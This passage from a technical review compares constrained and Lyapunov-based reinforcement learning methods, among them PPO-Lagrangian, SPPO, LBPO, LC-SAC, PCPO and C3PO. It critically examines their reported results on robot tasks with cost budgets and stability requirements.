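As a remedy, Stooke and colleagues propose adding two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current overspending and one that responds when the cost is rising. In the example, adding just the current overspending to the accumulated total brings the cost down to the budget in about eight rounds. The cost then dips to about 2.75 and afterwards never exceeds the budget by more than 0.02. Stooke and colleagues report that the full method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, the benchmark that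 Ray and colleagues introduced. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the control approach with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances to the cost. It treats the classic multiplier and the version by Stooke and colleagues as special cases.

Stooke and colleagues judge that the Lyapunov approach to cost budgets showed mixed gains over Lagrangian methods in the experiments published with it, is harder to implement, and lacks clear guidance on tuning. They describe their own method as nearly as simple to implement as the ordinary Lagrangian one.

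### How the Lyapunov methods set their prices

SPPO avoids this cause of oscillation because its multiplier is computed afresh each round and can't accumulate past errors. For the two-speed robot at its budget limit, where $e = 0$, the projection formula gives $\lambda = 2.5$ immediately, however strong the KL penalty is.

The memory in PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier does, however, help it correct persistent violations. If SPPO's cost network keeps underestimating the total cost, SPPO can stay over budget indefinitely. PPO-Lagrangian can measure the cost directly from the recorded runs, and its multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is over budget. Control engineers use integral terms to remove persistent errors in the same way.

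Action projection computes a separate multiplier for every state the robot visits. In the earlier single-joint example, a proposed action of 0.5 had a multiplier of 0.2, while a proposed action of 0.05 would pass unchanged, with a multiplier of zero. The layer minimises the distance from the proposed action without using the reward, so its multiplier measures how far the constraint moves the action, not the return per unit of cost. A large correction may therefore reduce the return far less than a small one that ruins a manoeuvre.

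An algorithm can also learn a multiplier for each state, using a neural network that takes the state as input. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, compared a multiplier network with a single multiplier, both on top of TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that preceded PPO. The network tended to produce higher costs, most clearly on the Swimmer and Ant robots. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a likely reason. Raising the multiplier at one state also changes it at other states, because all states share the network's weights, and this amplifies the oscillation that a single multiplier already has.

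POLYC and LPPO have no multiplier in this sense. The designer sets their $\beta$, and it stays the same however often the agent violates the Lyapunov condition. In the cost-budget branch, the equivalent is PPO with a fixed penalty on cost, which *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, includes as a baseline under the name PPOCost. A fixed weight can't oscillate, but the strength of LPPO's penalty isn't really constant, because $\beta$ multiplies the change in a function $L$ that is itself still training. If $L$ doubles in scale, the same movement of the robot reduces the reward by twice as much.

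| Method | Price on violation | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | One, changing each round | Accumulated overspending |
| SPPO | One, recalculated each round | The averaged condition for that update |
| Action projection | One for each state | The condition at that state |
| LBPO | One, changing each round | Barrier strength divided by the allowance $e$ |
| POLYC and LPPO | One, fixed | The designer |

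Strictly, a Lagrange multiplier belongs to a particular constraint and is zero when that constraint has no effect on the solution. The weights in SPPO and action projection meet this definition within each update, and the weight in PPO-Lagrangian meets it if training converges. LBPO's weight only approximates a multiplier, because it is positive even when plenty of budget remains. POLYC and LPPO are penalty methods.

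### A learned price on Lyapunov violation

In *LC-SAC*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) weight a stability condition with a learned multiplier. Their algorithm extends soft actor-critic (SAC) rather than PPO, but their experiments vary only how the Lyapunov condition enters training.

Kushwaha and Biron compute the Lyapunov function $L$ before training and keep it fixed. They record runs of a simple controller with random noise added, and fit a linear model $z' = Az + Bu$ to the data. Here $u$ is the action, and $z$ contains the tracking error (the difference between the current and desired states) and some nonlinear functions of it. For a linear system, a standard formula gives the controller with the lowest quadratic cost, and the total cost it will incur from each state has the form $z^\top P z$. This total falls as the controller runs, so they use it as $L$.

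During training, the model predicts the next state for each action the policy would take, and the violation is $\max(0, L(z') - L(z))$. The policy's loss includes $\lambda$ times the average of the worst quarter of violations in each batch. They compared four agents:

- SAC, trained on reward alone.
- LC-SAC, with the learned multiplier on the worst quarter of violations.
- LC-SAC-Mean, which uses the average of all violations and applies the penalty at full strength from the start, whereas LC-SAC phases it in.
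- Lyap-RS-SAC, which has no constraint and adds $w(L(z) - \gamma L(z'))$ to the reward, with the weight $w$ set automatically.

The tasks were to stabilise a system at a fixed point or make it follow a moving reference. The systems were a pole on a cart, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane (2D) and a quadrotor moving freely (3D). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best evaluation reward over five seeds.

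| Task | SAC | LC-SAC | LC-SAC-Mean | Lyap-RS-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stabilise | 105.8 ± 52 | 110.2 ± 44 | 131.7 ± 1 | 130.1 ± 1 |
| Cart-pole, track | 112.9 ± 52 | 115.8 ± 43 | 140.5 ± 1 | 137.1 ± 3 |
| 2D quadrotor, stabilise | 123.9 ± 16 | 113.1 ± 15 | 115.8 ± 15 | 67.4 ± 39 |
| 2D quadrotor, track | 195.6 ± 11 | 180.5 ± 14 | 188.7 ± 7 | 45.9 ± 41 |
| 3D quadrotor, stabilise | 165.7 ± 23 | 150.8 ± 5 | 146.0 ± 16 | 11.9 ± 12 |
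| 3D quadrotor, track | 147.3 ± 10 | 125.5 ± 7 | 135.9 ± 14 | 8.2 ± 2 |

The largest gain, 25% for LC-SAC-Mean on cart-pole stabilisation, comes from a single failed SAC run. Kushwaha and Biron report that SAC's score includes a collapsed seed and that seed scores went as low as 1.7. One run at 1.7 and four at about 132 would give the reported 105.8 ± 52. SAC's successful runs were therefore probably as good as LC-SAC-Mean's, but one of its five runs failed while none of LC-SAC-Mean's did. LC-SAC also had a failed run on this task. The constraint may well prevent such collapses, but five seeds are too few to show that it does.

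On the quadrotors, both constrained agents scored 4 to 15% below SAC in every task, although the abstract says they matched or improved on SAC in the stabilisation tasks. Most of these gaps are less than two standard errors. The clear exception is LC-SAC's 15% loss on 3D tracking, which is roughly four standard errors. The claim of lower variance is also only partly true. LC-SAC's spread was lower than SAC's on both 3D tasks, most of all on stabilisation (5 against 23), but higher on 2D tracking (14 against 11). LC-SAC-Mean's spread was higher than SAC's on 3D tracking (14 against 10).

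This Lyapunov function is poorly suited to tracking. When the reference moves away, the error can grow whatever the quadrotor does, so $L$ sometimes has to rise. Kushwaha and Biron give this as the reason for the lost return. The multiplier's update rule probably lowers the return further, because it keeps increasing the penalty for violations the agent can't avoid. After each batch, $\lambda$ changes by 0.001 times the violation minus a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. A violation can't be negative, so $\lambda$ can fall by at most $10^{-9}$ per update. In practice it only rises, up to its cap of 50. Late in training on 3D tracking, the average violation was still about 0.099. With one update per environment step, violations of that size would add about 35 to $\lambda$ over the run.

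LC-SAC avoids PPO-Lagrangian's oscillation mostly because its multiplier can't decrease. The penalty vanishes in states where $L$ is already falling, as Kushwaha and Biron point out, but this happens because the penalty takes a maximum with zero, not because the multiplier changes.

On the quadrotors, reward shaping earned 46% less reward than SAC on 2D stabilisation, 77% less on 2D tracking and 93 to 94% less on the two 3D tasks. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping terms $w(L(z) - \gamma L(z'))$ cancel, leaving only the first and last values of $L$. By a well-known theorem, adding such terms doesn't change which policy is best, so this kind of shaping can't substitute for a constraint. The lost reward is therefore a failure of learning, which Kushwaha and Biron attribute to a badly scaled automatic weight $w$ that made the added term swamp the task reward. They conclude that a hard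 constraint is essential, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

The learned multiplier failed in a similar way when $L$ was badly scaled. In an earlier version of the 3D tracking experiment, the fitted model was unstable and the violation reached 868. At the maximum multiplier, this gives a penalty of 43,400, compared with a task reward of about 5 to 10. The return was about 34, and corrections to the model raised the return to between 125 and 136. The scale of $L$ relative to the reward may matter as much as whether the penalty is a constraint or a shaping term.

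The main correction divides the matrix $A$ by the size of its largest eigenvalue whenever that size is above 1. For the cart-pole it was 1.31, so without control some errors grow by about 31% per step. An upright pole does fall over if nobody balances it, so the correction removes a real instability from the model. A violation near zero in the corrected model is therefore weak evidence that the actual pole is stable.

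*LC-SAC* doesn't test a fixed weight on the same violation, which is LPPO's approach, so we can't tell whether learning the multiplier helped. The results also don't transfer directly to PPO. SAC's gradient passes through the predicted next state, so the policy learns which way to change an action to lower $L$. PPO only makes the recorded actions more or less probable, within the limits set by clipping. POLYC and LPPO also learn $L$ during training, so its scale can drift in a way that LC-SAC's cannot. The conflict between a moving reference and a decreasing $L$ would arise with PPO too, but we can't predict its size from *LC-SAC*.

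### Steadier prices without a Lyapunov function

Two recent methods address the oscillation directly and keep the single budget on total cost. PPO-EAL, by Ding and colleagues, retains PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty on overspending. With $x = \mathcal{D}_\pi(s_0) - d_0$ for the amount over budget and $\nu$ for the penalty's strength, it maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda x - \tfrac{\nu}{2}\left([x]_+\right)^2$$

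The effective weight on cost is now $\lambda + \nu[x]_+$, which rises as soon as the policy goes over budget, even before $\lambda$ is updated. For the two-speed robot with $\lambda = 2.3$, which is slightly too low, the best policy under PPO-Lagrangian is to always go fast, at a cost of 5. With $\nu = 1$, the best policy has a cost of 3.2. The penalty doesn't help if $\lambda$ is slightly too high. It is zero below the budget, so the robot still slows down completely.

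A variant, PPO-EAL-m, also raises the multiplier when the cost has grown since the last round and lowers it when the cost has shrunk. Ding and colleagues call this momentum, but it is the same idea as the derivative term in Stooke and colleagues' controller.

They prove that a large enough finite penalty weight $\nu$ makes solutions of the penalised problem match those of the original one, at least locally. In their experiments, which don't test this result, they set $\nu$ equal to the multiplier's learning rate and describe it as a mild stabiliser that keeps the match only approximate. When they raised $\nu$ to 50 or 100 times that value, the robot broke some of its limits. Their printed update formula squares the estimated change in cost instead of the amount over budget, so it penalises any increase in cost, even one the budget allows.

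In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had limits on how often its joints could exceed a set angle, speed and torque. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps.

| Algorithm | Angle exceeded (limit 1%) | Speed exceeded (limit 0.1%) | Torque exceeded (limit 0.005%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
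| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

PPO-Lagrangian met all three limits with 0.4% less reward than PPO, so the constraints hardly conflicted with the task. The higher reward of PPO-EAL-m must come from better training, since a constraint can't raise the best possible return. The same reasoning applies to a robot-arm task where PPO scored 18.5 and PPO-EAL scored 35.4.

These results are for one random seed. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL-m met every limit in two runs, missed one narrowly in a third and failed in the other two. Without momentum, PPO-EAL met every limit in only one run. Ding and colleagues don't report the same test for PPO-Lagrangian, so we can't tell which method is more reliable.

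They also trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, then ran 20 trials on a real arm. PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of attempts and PPO in 30%. In successful attempts, the average peak contact force fell from 53.4 N with PPO to 28.7 N with PPO-EAL and 21.5 N with momentum. Hardware evidence like this is rare and valuable, but even the lowest average exceeds the 15 N threshold used in training, and the comparison did not include PPO-Lagrangian.

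Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), by Yang and colleagues, replaces the multiplier with a barrier on total cost. While the policy is well within budget, the implied multiplier is $1/(\tau s)$, where $s$ is the unspent budget. It depends only on the current policy, so it does not accumulate error. With $\tau = 20$, the two-speed robot settles where the implied multiplier equals 2.5, at $s = 0.02$, and loses 0.05 of return compared with the best policy. Yang and colleagues derive a general bound of $1/\tau$ per constraint on the return lost to the barrier, and the robot's loss equals this bound. When the policy is near the limit, PCPO also gives the agent a bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost, which adds a second term to the bound.

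The PCPO tests used four simulated robots with speed limits and six seeds. PCPO takes trust-region steps rather than PPO's clipped ones, so the closest comparison is TRPO-Lagrangian. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot (budget) | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian cost | PCPO return | PCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1307 ± 164 | 259 ± 40 | 1342 ± 59 | 239 ± 3 |
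| Walker (333) | 2785 ± 543 | 295 ± 61 | 3572 ± 271 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant (465) | 3444 ± 374 | 467 ± 110 | 3752 ± 228 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3303 ± 1634 | 515 ± 294 | 3747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 |

PCPO's average cost was 3 to 6% below budget on all four robots, and its cost varied far less between seeds. IPO, which uses the same kind of barrier, earned slightly more reward on Ant and HalfCheetah but went over budget on both.

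However, the settings favoured PCPO. Yang and colleagues capped TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 2, while PCPO's implied weight on the constraint could rise to 20. In the two-speed example, a robot with a cap of 2 would always go fast, however long it trained. Some of TRPO-Lagrangian's constraint violation may therefore come from the cap rather than from any delay in its multiplier. Yang and colleagues also tuned the exploration bonus separately for each setting.

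The theoretical claim that PCPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods in total violations grows without limit is less well supported than the experimental results. The proof derives a worst-case lower bound on each method's improvement per round and shows that PCPO's bound is higher. The conclusion that PCPO's actual violations are lower doesn't follow from this, because a method with a higher bound can still do worse in a particular run.

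## Reward and violations on tasks with a cost budget

Chow and colleagues compared SPPO and action projection with unconstrained PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on four simulated tasks, and ran each algorithm with ten random seeds. The agent steers a simple vehicle in the two "Point" tasks and controls a four-legged robot in Ant-Gather.

| Task | Reward | Constraint cost | Steps per run | Budget (PPO methods) |
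|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Running fast | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Moving round a circle of radius 15 | 1 per step more than 2.5 left or right of the centre | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 10 per apple, −10 per bomb | 1 per bomb | 15 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | 10 per apple, −20 per bomb, −20 for falling | 1 per bomb | Up to 500 | 5 |

The constraint conflicts with the reward much more in some of these tasks than in others. HalfCheetah-Safe rewards the same speed that the constraint limits, and in Point-Circle the vehicle can't complete a lap without leaving the permitted strip. But in the two gathering tasks, bombs already lower the reward. An agent that maximised reward well enough would avoid most of them without a constraint, so exceeding the budget there is partly a failure to learn.

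The paper reports the results as learning curves, with no table of numbers. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the cost budgets, and PPO-Lagrangian's cost kept moving above and below them. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost under the budgets and kept it there, with returns that Chow and colleagues called "reasonable".

Their appendix goes through the tasks one by one, and the picture is less uniform. With PPO, the Lagrangian method went over budget during training on HalfCheetah-Safe, Point-Gather and Ant-Gather, while the Lyapunov methods did not. On Point-Circle it did about as well as they did on both return and violations. The cases where the Lagrangian method earned much less reward all come from a parallel set of experiments with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. Even there, it earned far more than the Lyapunov methods on Point-Circle, though it broke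 the constraint more often. So for PPO, these experiments support a claim about violations, and say little about return. (One of the DDPG settings is also odd. Ant-Gather has 8 bombs per run and the DDPG budget was 10, so as described no agent could exceed it.)

Action projection often converged faster than SPPO and with fewer violations. Chow and colleagues attribute this to less conservative updates and smoother gradients. DDPG generally learned faster than PPO because it reuses old data, but PPO stayed within the cost budget better. Chow and colleagues don't discuss whether the Lyapunov methods reached their final return sooner or later than unconstrained PPO.

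The Lagrangian method's results depend on the starting value of the multiplier, and Chow and colleagues searched for a good one, so the comparison was fair to the method in that respect. They chose every algorithm's settings by return and a "certain degree of constraint satisfaction". They don't define that degree, and a different weighting of the two criteria could have led to different settings.

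### Robots that must not hit things

Chow and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to find its way through an office building to a goal 5 to 10 metres away and out of sight. They used only the DDPG versions in this study. The robot received its speed, the relative position of the goal and 64 noisy distance readings, and chose how fast to drive and turn. The constraint cost measured the impact of collisions, with a budget of 100 per run. They limited total impact rather than banning contact so that the robot could brush lightly against a wall but not ram it.

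Every method, including both Lyapunov methods, ended training above the budget. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the learned functions, randomness in the task and perhaps too tight a budget. We can't say how large the overrun was in physical terms, because the budget of 100 must be on a different scale from their printed formula. That formula divides the robot's speed at each contact by the number of steps, which comes to about 2 for a whole run at the robot's top speed of 7 km/h.

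The Lyapunov methods had the highest success rates, averaged over 50 training runs. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal before using up its collision budget. Unconstrained DDPG often got closer to the goal, but it had a lower success rate because it ran out of budget more often. The ranking therefore depends on counting a robot that reaches the goal over budget as a failure. This is reasonable for a 150 kg robot, but success rate doesn't measure return.

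Chow and colleagues also tested the methods in a larger building, 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. All methods succeeded less often as the distance grew, but the Lyapunov methods still succeeded more often than the others and had lower collision costs. They then put the action-projection policy on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through corridors and around people. Unlike the simulated robot, it wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped, and when it found no clear path it sometimes stopped rather than squeeze past an obstacle. They tested no other algorithm on the real robot, so although the policy transferred from simulation, we can't tell whether the Lyapunov condition was the reason.

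*Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2023) tests an algorithm called LPPO, but the L stands for Lagrangian, so its results are not evidence about Lyapunov methods. The algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian with a cost on driving fast within half a metre of an obstacle. Unconstrained PPO started to converge earlier than LPPO but broke the constraint more during training.

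| After training | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 96.25% | 94.5% |
| Collided | 3.75% | 3.5% |
| Average closest distance to an obstacle | 0.61 m | 0.67 m |

The difference in collisions is tiny, equivalent to one crash in 400 trials. The larger change is that the constrained vehicle neither finished nor collided in 2% of its trials. Angulo and colleagues explain that it sometimes stopped abruptly instead of risking a collision. Their finding about speed is a useful reference point for constrained PPO, but it can't show whether a Lyapunov condition slows learning.

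### LBPO on Safety Gym

Sikchi and colleagues report the numbers missing from the earlier experiments. They tested LBPO, which has a logarithmic barrier in its objective, on 12 Safety Gym tasks. Three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) each had to reach a series of goals or push a box to them, at two difficulty levels, while avoiding hazards. The budget was 25 per 1,000-step run. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with three seeds, and all the constrained algorithms started from the same safe policy. LBPO collects 30,000 steps for each update, so it produced roughly 670 policies per seed.

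PPO's policies were over budget in 98 to 100% of updates, and LBPO's in 0 to 34%. The four Doggo tasks don't help with this comparison, since no constrained method earned more than 8% of PPO's return on them. LBPO, CPO and action projection never exceeded the budget on Doggo, but a robot that hardly moves stays within budget whichever method trained it. The next table omits these tasks and gives the share of policies over budget and the final return as a percentage of PPO's.

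| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: over budget | PPO-Lagrangian: return | LBPO: over budget | LBPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 48% | 83% | 4% | 48% |
| PointGoal2 | 60% | 20% | 34% | 3% |
| PointPush1 | 51% | 66% | 0% | 68% |
| PointPush2 | 51% | 48% | 0% | 36% |
| CarGoal1 | 56% | 45% | 3% | 38% |
| CarGoal2 | 61% | 7% | 0% | 21% |
| CarPush1 | 39% | 70% | 1% | 49% |
| CarPush2 | 58% | 35% | 3% | 43% |

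LBPO violated the constraint less often than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight tasks and earned more reward on three. Its one bad result was on PointGoal2, which may be because it had no valid baseline to start from. Sikchi and colleagues couldn't find a safe policy for that task even by training on cost alone.

On average over the eight tasks, LBPO kept about 38% of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian kept about 47%. PPO was over budget almost all the time, so its return includes an unknown amount of reward that no policy within budget could earn. Neither percentage therefore measures how much reward a policy must give up to be safe.

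The tables also record only how often policies exceeded the budget. The amount of excess appears only in plots, some of which cut off PPO's curve because its cost was so high. This amount matters a good deal for the constrained methods, because PPO-Lagrangian aims exactly at the budget, whereas LBPO aims below it. We'd expect PPO-Lagrangian to exceed the budget about half the time even if its errors were tiny, and its average is 53%.

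LBPO's much lower violation frequency could therefore come mostly from its safety margin. If so, PPO-Lagrangian might do nearly as well with its budget set to 20 instead of 25. Sikchi and colleagues didn't try this experiment, which would take little compute. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the Lyapunov condition.

### A control with only the recovery rule

CPO and action projection both use a recovery rule after a violation. Sikchi and colleagues suspected that this rule, rather than the constrained update, was keeping the cost near the limit. To test this, they built a control called BACKTRACK, which maximises only reward while its policy is within budget. Once the policy goes over, BACKTRACK minimises only cost until the policy is safe again.

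With such an algorithm, the robot with two speeds would speed up until it exceeded the budget, slow down until it was back within it, and repeat. The algorithm can only correct violations after they happen. The averages below cover the eight Point and Car tasks.

| Method | Policies over budget | Return relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.6% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
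| Action projection | 49% | 30% |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that BACKTRACK is competitive with CPO and action projection on both measures, and that recovery alone is therefore enough to explain how those two methods perform. They also found that CPO and action projection took many recovery steps over the first 400 updates, often about as many as BACKTRACK. This counts against both methods, because recovery steps would rarely be needed if the constrained update worked as intended.

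In the table, however, BACKTRACK was over budget more often than CPO on seven of the eight tasks and more often than action projection on six. It also earned a higher return than each of them on six tasks. The constrained updates therefore seem to trade some return for somewhat fewer violations. Some of these differences may be noise, since there were only three seeds and the tables give no measure of spread, but the results don't support the claim that recovery explains everything.

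Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own version of action projection because the original code wasn't available. It used distillation to imitate the corrected actions, and they report that the resulting errors led to frequent violations. A poor score could therefore reflect the imitation step more than the projection itself. They also added a line search that the original doesn't have. The CPO results need care too, because they differ significantly from those that Ray and colleagues published for Safety Gym. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the difference to starting CPO from a safe policy.

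They didn't test SPPO, but we expect it to depend on recovery much as CPO does, because the two use the same averaged condition. Chow and colleagues don't report which of their results used the recovery rule, so those results can't rule this out.

### How large the violations are

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) includes a later benchmark that reports the sizes LBPO's tables leave out. Its method, C3PO, adds a penalty to PPO's objective if an update would use more than 5% of the unused budget. This is SPPO's averaged condition with a twentieth of the allowance and a penalty instead of the projection. The two-speed robot, which starts with 2 units to spare, would need about 45 updates to use 90% of them. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early can get stuck there with a poor return, so approaching it slowly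 should produce a better final policy.

The experiment compared C3PO, six other constrained methods and unconstrained PPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Training lasted 10 million steps with five seeds, and the cost budget was 25. The last column gives the highest return among the constrained methods whose average final cost was within budget.

| Task | PPO return | PPO cost | C3PO return | C3PO cost | Best return within budget |
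|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5402 | 887 | 3043 | 15.0 | 3122 |
| HalfCheetah | 6583 | 976 | 2458 | 13.3 | 3033 |
| Humanoid | 6138 | 783 | 5389 | 1.2 | 5877 |
| Hopper | 1810 | 435 | 1674 | 9.9 | 1674 |
| CarButton | 18.2 | 378 | 2.3 | 53.4 | −1.2 |
| PointGoal | 26.6 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 37.9 | 19.3 |
| RacecarCircle | 40.8 | 200 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| PointPush | 0.9 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 20.2 | 4.5 |

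PPO finished between 18 and 951 units over budget. PPO-Lagrangian ended over budget on four of the eight tasks and CPO on five, but their largest excesses were about 14 and 8.5 units. Counting violations therefore understates how much both methods reduced overspending relative to PPO.

The amount of return lost by meeting the budget varies widely between tasks. On Humanoid and Hopper, the best constrained method kept more than 90% of PPO's return. On HalfCheetah it kept 46%, which is probably close to the most that any algorithm could keep. Three methods finished between 3020 and 3036 there, which suggests that the speed limit caps the return at about that level. On CarButton, the only method that met the budget had a negative return. On PointPush, C3PO earned more than unconstrained PPO, so PPO must have failed to learn the task.

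Because results vary so much between tasks, an average such as LBPO's 38% depends heavily on which tasks it includes. A comparison on a single task is more informative. LBPO kept 48% of PPO's return on PointGoal1, whereas the best method that stayed within budget in Milosevic and colleagues' PointGoal test kept 73%. The simulators and training lengths differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that LBPO loses a fair amount of reward by being more conservative than the budget requires.

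C3PO had the best return within budget on only two tasks, and on CarButton and PointGoal it ended well over the limit. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't beat trust-region methods everywhere, and argue for it on the basis of its consistent results across the whole set of tasks.

### Current methods and the missing baseline

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add a correction to PPO-Lagrangian that acts only while the policy is over budget. The correction is weaker where a small change in the network's weights has a large effect on cost, so that the policy doesn't overshoot on its way back under budget. They tested it on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with a budget of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps, and measured how long each violation lasted. The table shows averages over the nine tasks. An epoch is 20,000 steps, and the PID method is the control-theory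 multiplier by Stooke and colleagues.

| Method | Epochs needed to get back within budget | Total epochs over budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.3 | 115 |
| PID Lagrangian | 8.5 | 126 |
| CSPO | 4.5 | 78 |

The PID method recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian but was over budget for slightly more epochs in total. It must have crossed the limit more often and for shorter periods, as we'd expect from damping a large oscillation into a small one. CSPO improved on both measures. If the totals cover the last 70% of training, when the paper measures violation frequency, CSPO was over budget in about 22% of epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in about 33%.

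CSPO's average final cost was within budget on every task, and on all four navigation tasks it had the highest return of the methods that stayed within budget. On HalfCheetah, its return was 2008, compared with 2871 for FOCOPS, an older method that also stayed within budget. Belouadah and colleagues didn't include unconstrained PPO, so their results can't show how much the constraint reduces return.

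Their results for PPO-Lagrangian also differ from those of Milosevic and colleagues, although both teams used the same budget, number of seeds and number of steps. PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 on PointGoal and 1841 on HalfCheetah in one paper, and 9.4 and 3033 in the other. Its average cost was within budget in all four cases. One paper averages over the last 100 epochs and the other uses the final policy, but this is unlikely to explain a twofold gap. Differences in code or settings probably matter more. A new method can therefore look much better or worse than PPO-Lagrangian depending on which implementation it is compared with. The LBPO results need similar caution because they come from only three seeds.

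Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take yet another approach. Their algorithm, IP3O, adds a penalty to PPO that grows in proportion to the amount over budget, and a small bonus for being under it. The bonus levels off as the cost falls, so the agent gains little by being extremely cautious. With $x$ for the amount over budget, the implied price on a unit of cost is

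$$\eta \ \text{ if } x \geq 0, \qquad \eta\, e^{x/\alpha} \ \text{ if } x < 0$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the bonus fades.

The two-speed robot settles where the marginal penalty on cost equals 2.5, the extra return it earns per unit of cost. With $\eta = 5$, this is at $x = -\alpha \ln 2$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, its cost settles 0.35 below the budget and it loses 0.87 of return. For $\alpha = 0.1$, its cost settles only 0.07 below the budget. The example contradicts the paper's theorem that any $\eta$ at least as large as the ideal multiplier leads to a solution of the original problem. When $\eta$ is larger than the ideal multiplier, the bonus keeps the policy's cost below the limit, much as LBPO's barrier does.

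The experiments fit this account. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. Hazra and colleagues used 0.1 for their Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, where the policy also often broke the constraint. They compared IP3O with eight constrained methods and plain PPO, and report that it had the fewest violations overall on two of three benchmark suites. They again present the results as curves, and they chose a different $\alpha$ for each suite, so part of the advantage may come from tuning the margin. IPO's logarithmic barrier acts well before the limit, contrary to their claim that earlier penalty methods, including IPO, act only once the constraint is broken.

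None of these three benchmarks includes SPPO, action projection or LBPO. All three include CPO, which is a fair substitute for SPPO but not for the methods that try to apply the condition at each state. A comparison with LBPO would be the most interesting. Its policies were over budget in 6% of updates on the Point and Car tasks, far less often than CSPO's. However, LBPO started from a policy already trained to be safe, and it ran on an older simulator against baselines that its own authors had set up.

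## Reward, stability and learning speed on control tasks

PPO with a stability term has often earned more reward than PPO alone on tasks such as flying a drone along a set path. These tasks have no cost budget. The reward falls as the drone strays from the path, and a Lyapunov function that is zero on the path measures much the same deviation.

### LPPO on a simulated quadrotor

Gill and Constantiescu trained LPPO, POLYC and unconstrained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a target path, using ten random seeds for each method. The agent received 13 numbers describing its errors in position, orientation, velocity and rotation, and it chose the total thrust and three rotation rates. The target path was a recording of the quadrotor's own flight under a series of commands, so it was physically possible to follow.

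LPPO and POLYC reached a similar maximum reward, slightly higher than PPO's. In a sample flight after training, LPPO followed the path most accurately, POLYC was accurate until the very end, and PPO made the largest errors. These were single flights from one starting point, so the rewards over ten seeds are stronger evidence, although the paper shows them only as learning curves.

LPPO also converged faster than POLYC, but it is less clear whether it converged faster than PPO. In their conclusion, Gill and Constantiescu call their algorithms more sample efficient than existing ones, but for the quadrotor they make this claim only against POLYC and give no step counts for any algorithm. The answer also depends on how we define speed, because PPO levels off at a lower reward and so could be the first to reach its own maximum but the last to reach a given high reward.

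LPPO doesn't reuse old data, so its lead over POLYC might come from the required rate of decrease $\mu$, from giving $L$ the action as an input, or from tuning. Running LPPO with $\mu = 0$ would be an easy test of the first explanation.

The paper's plot of Lyapunov violations covers LSAC, POLYC and LAC (an earlier method that builds its Lyapunov function from a cost) on a pendulum task. It doesn't include LPPO or PPO, so it can't be used to compare them. LSAC had the fewest violations. POLYC's pendulum settled near upright but kept moving slightly, which may explain some of its violations, because $L$ rises whenever the pendulum moves away from the goal.

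### POLYC against PPO

Chang and Gao compared POLYC with PPO, SAC and LAC on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a car and two walking robots. They report the results mostly as plots and sample trajectories, with no table of scores.

In the pendulum experiment, Chang and Gao fitted a Lyapunov function to the policy that PPO had learned. They found many more violations than with POLYC, and no region satisfied the almost-Lyapunov conditions. The conditions also failed when they paired POLYC's policy with a standard quadratic function instead of the learned one, although the pendulum moved exactly as before. The number of violations therefore depends on the function as well as the policy, and PPO's count may be high partly because its function fitted badly.

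In the trajectories, POLYC and LAC brought the pendulum upright without letting it fall, while PPO and SAC sometimes let it swing down through the bottom first. Swinging down can be the faster way up when the motor is weak, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

On the quadrotor, POLYC learned to follow a horizontal path and LAC failed. Chang and Gao don't discuss PPO's performance on this task. All four methods learned to steer the car along the training path. POLYC also did well on a path not used in training, which Chang and Gao attribute to the large region from which its policy returns to the path.

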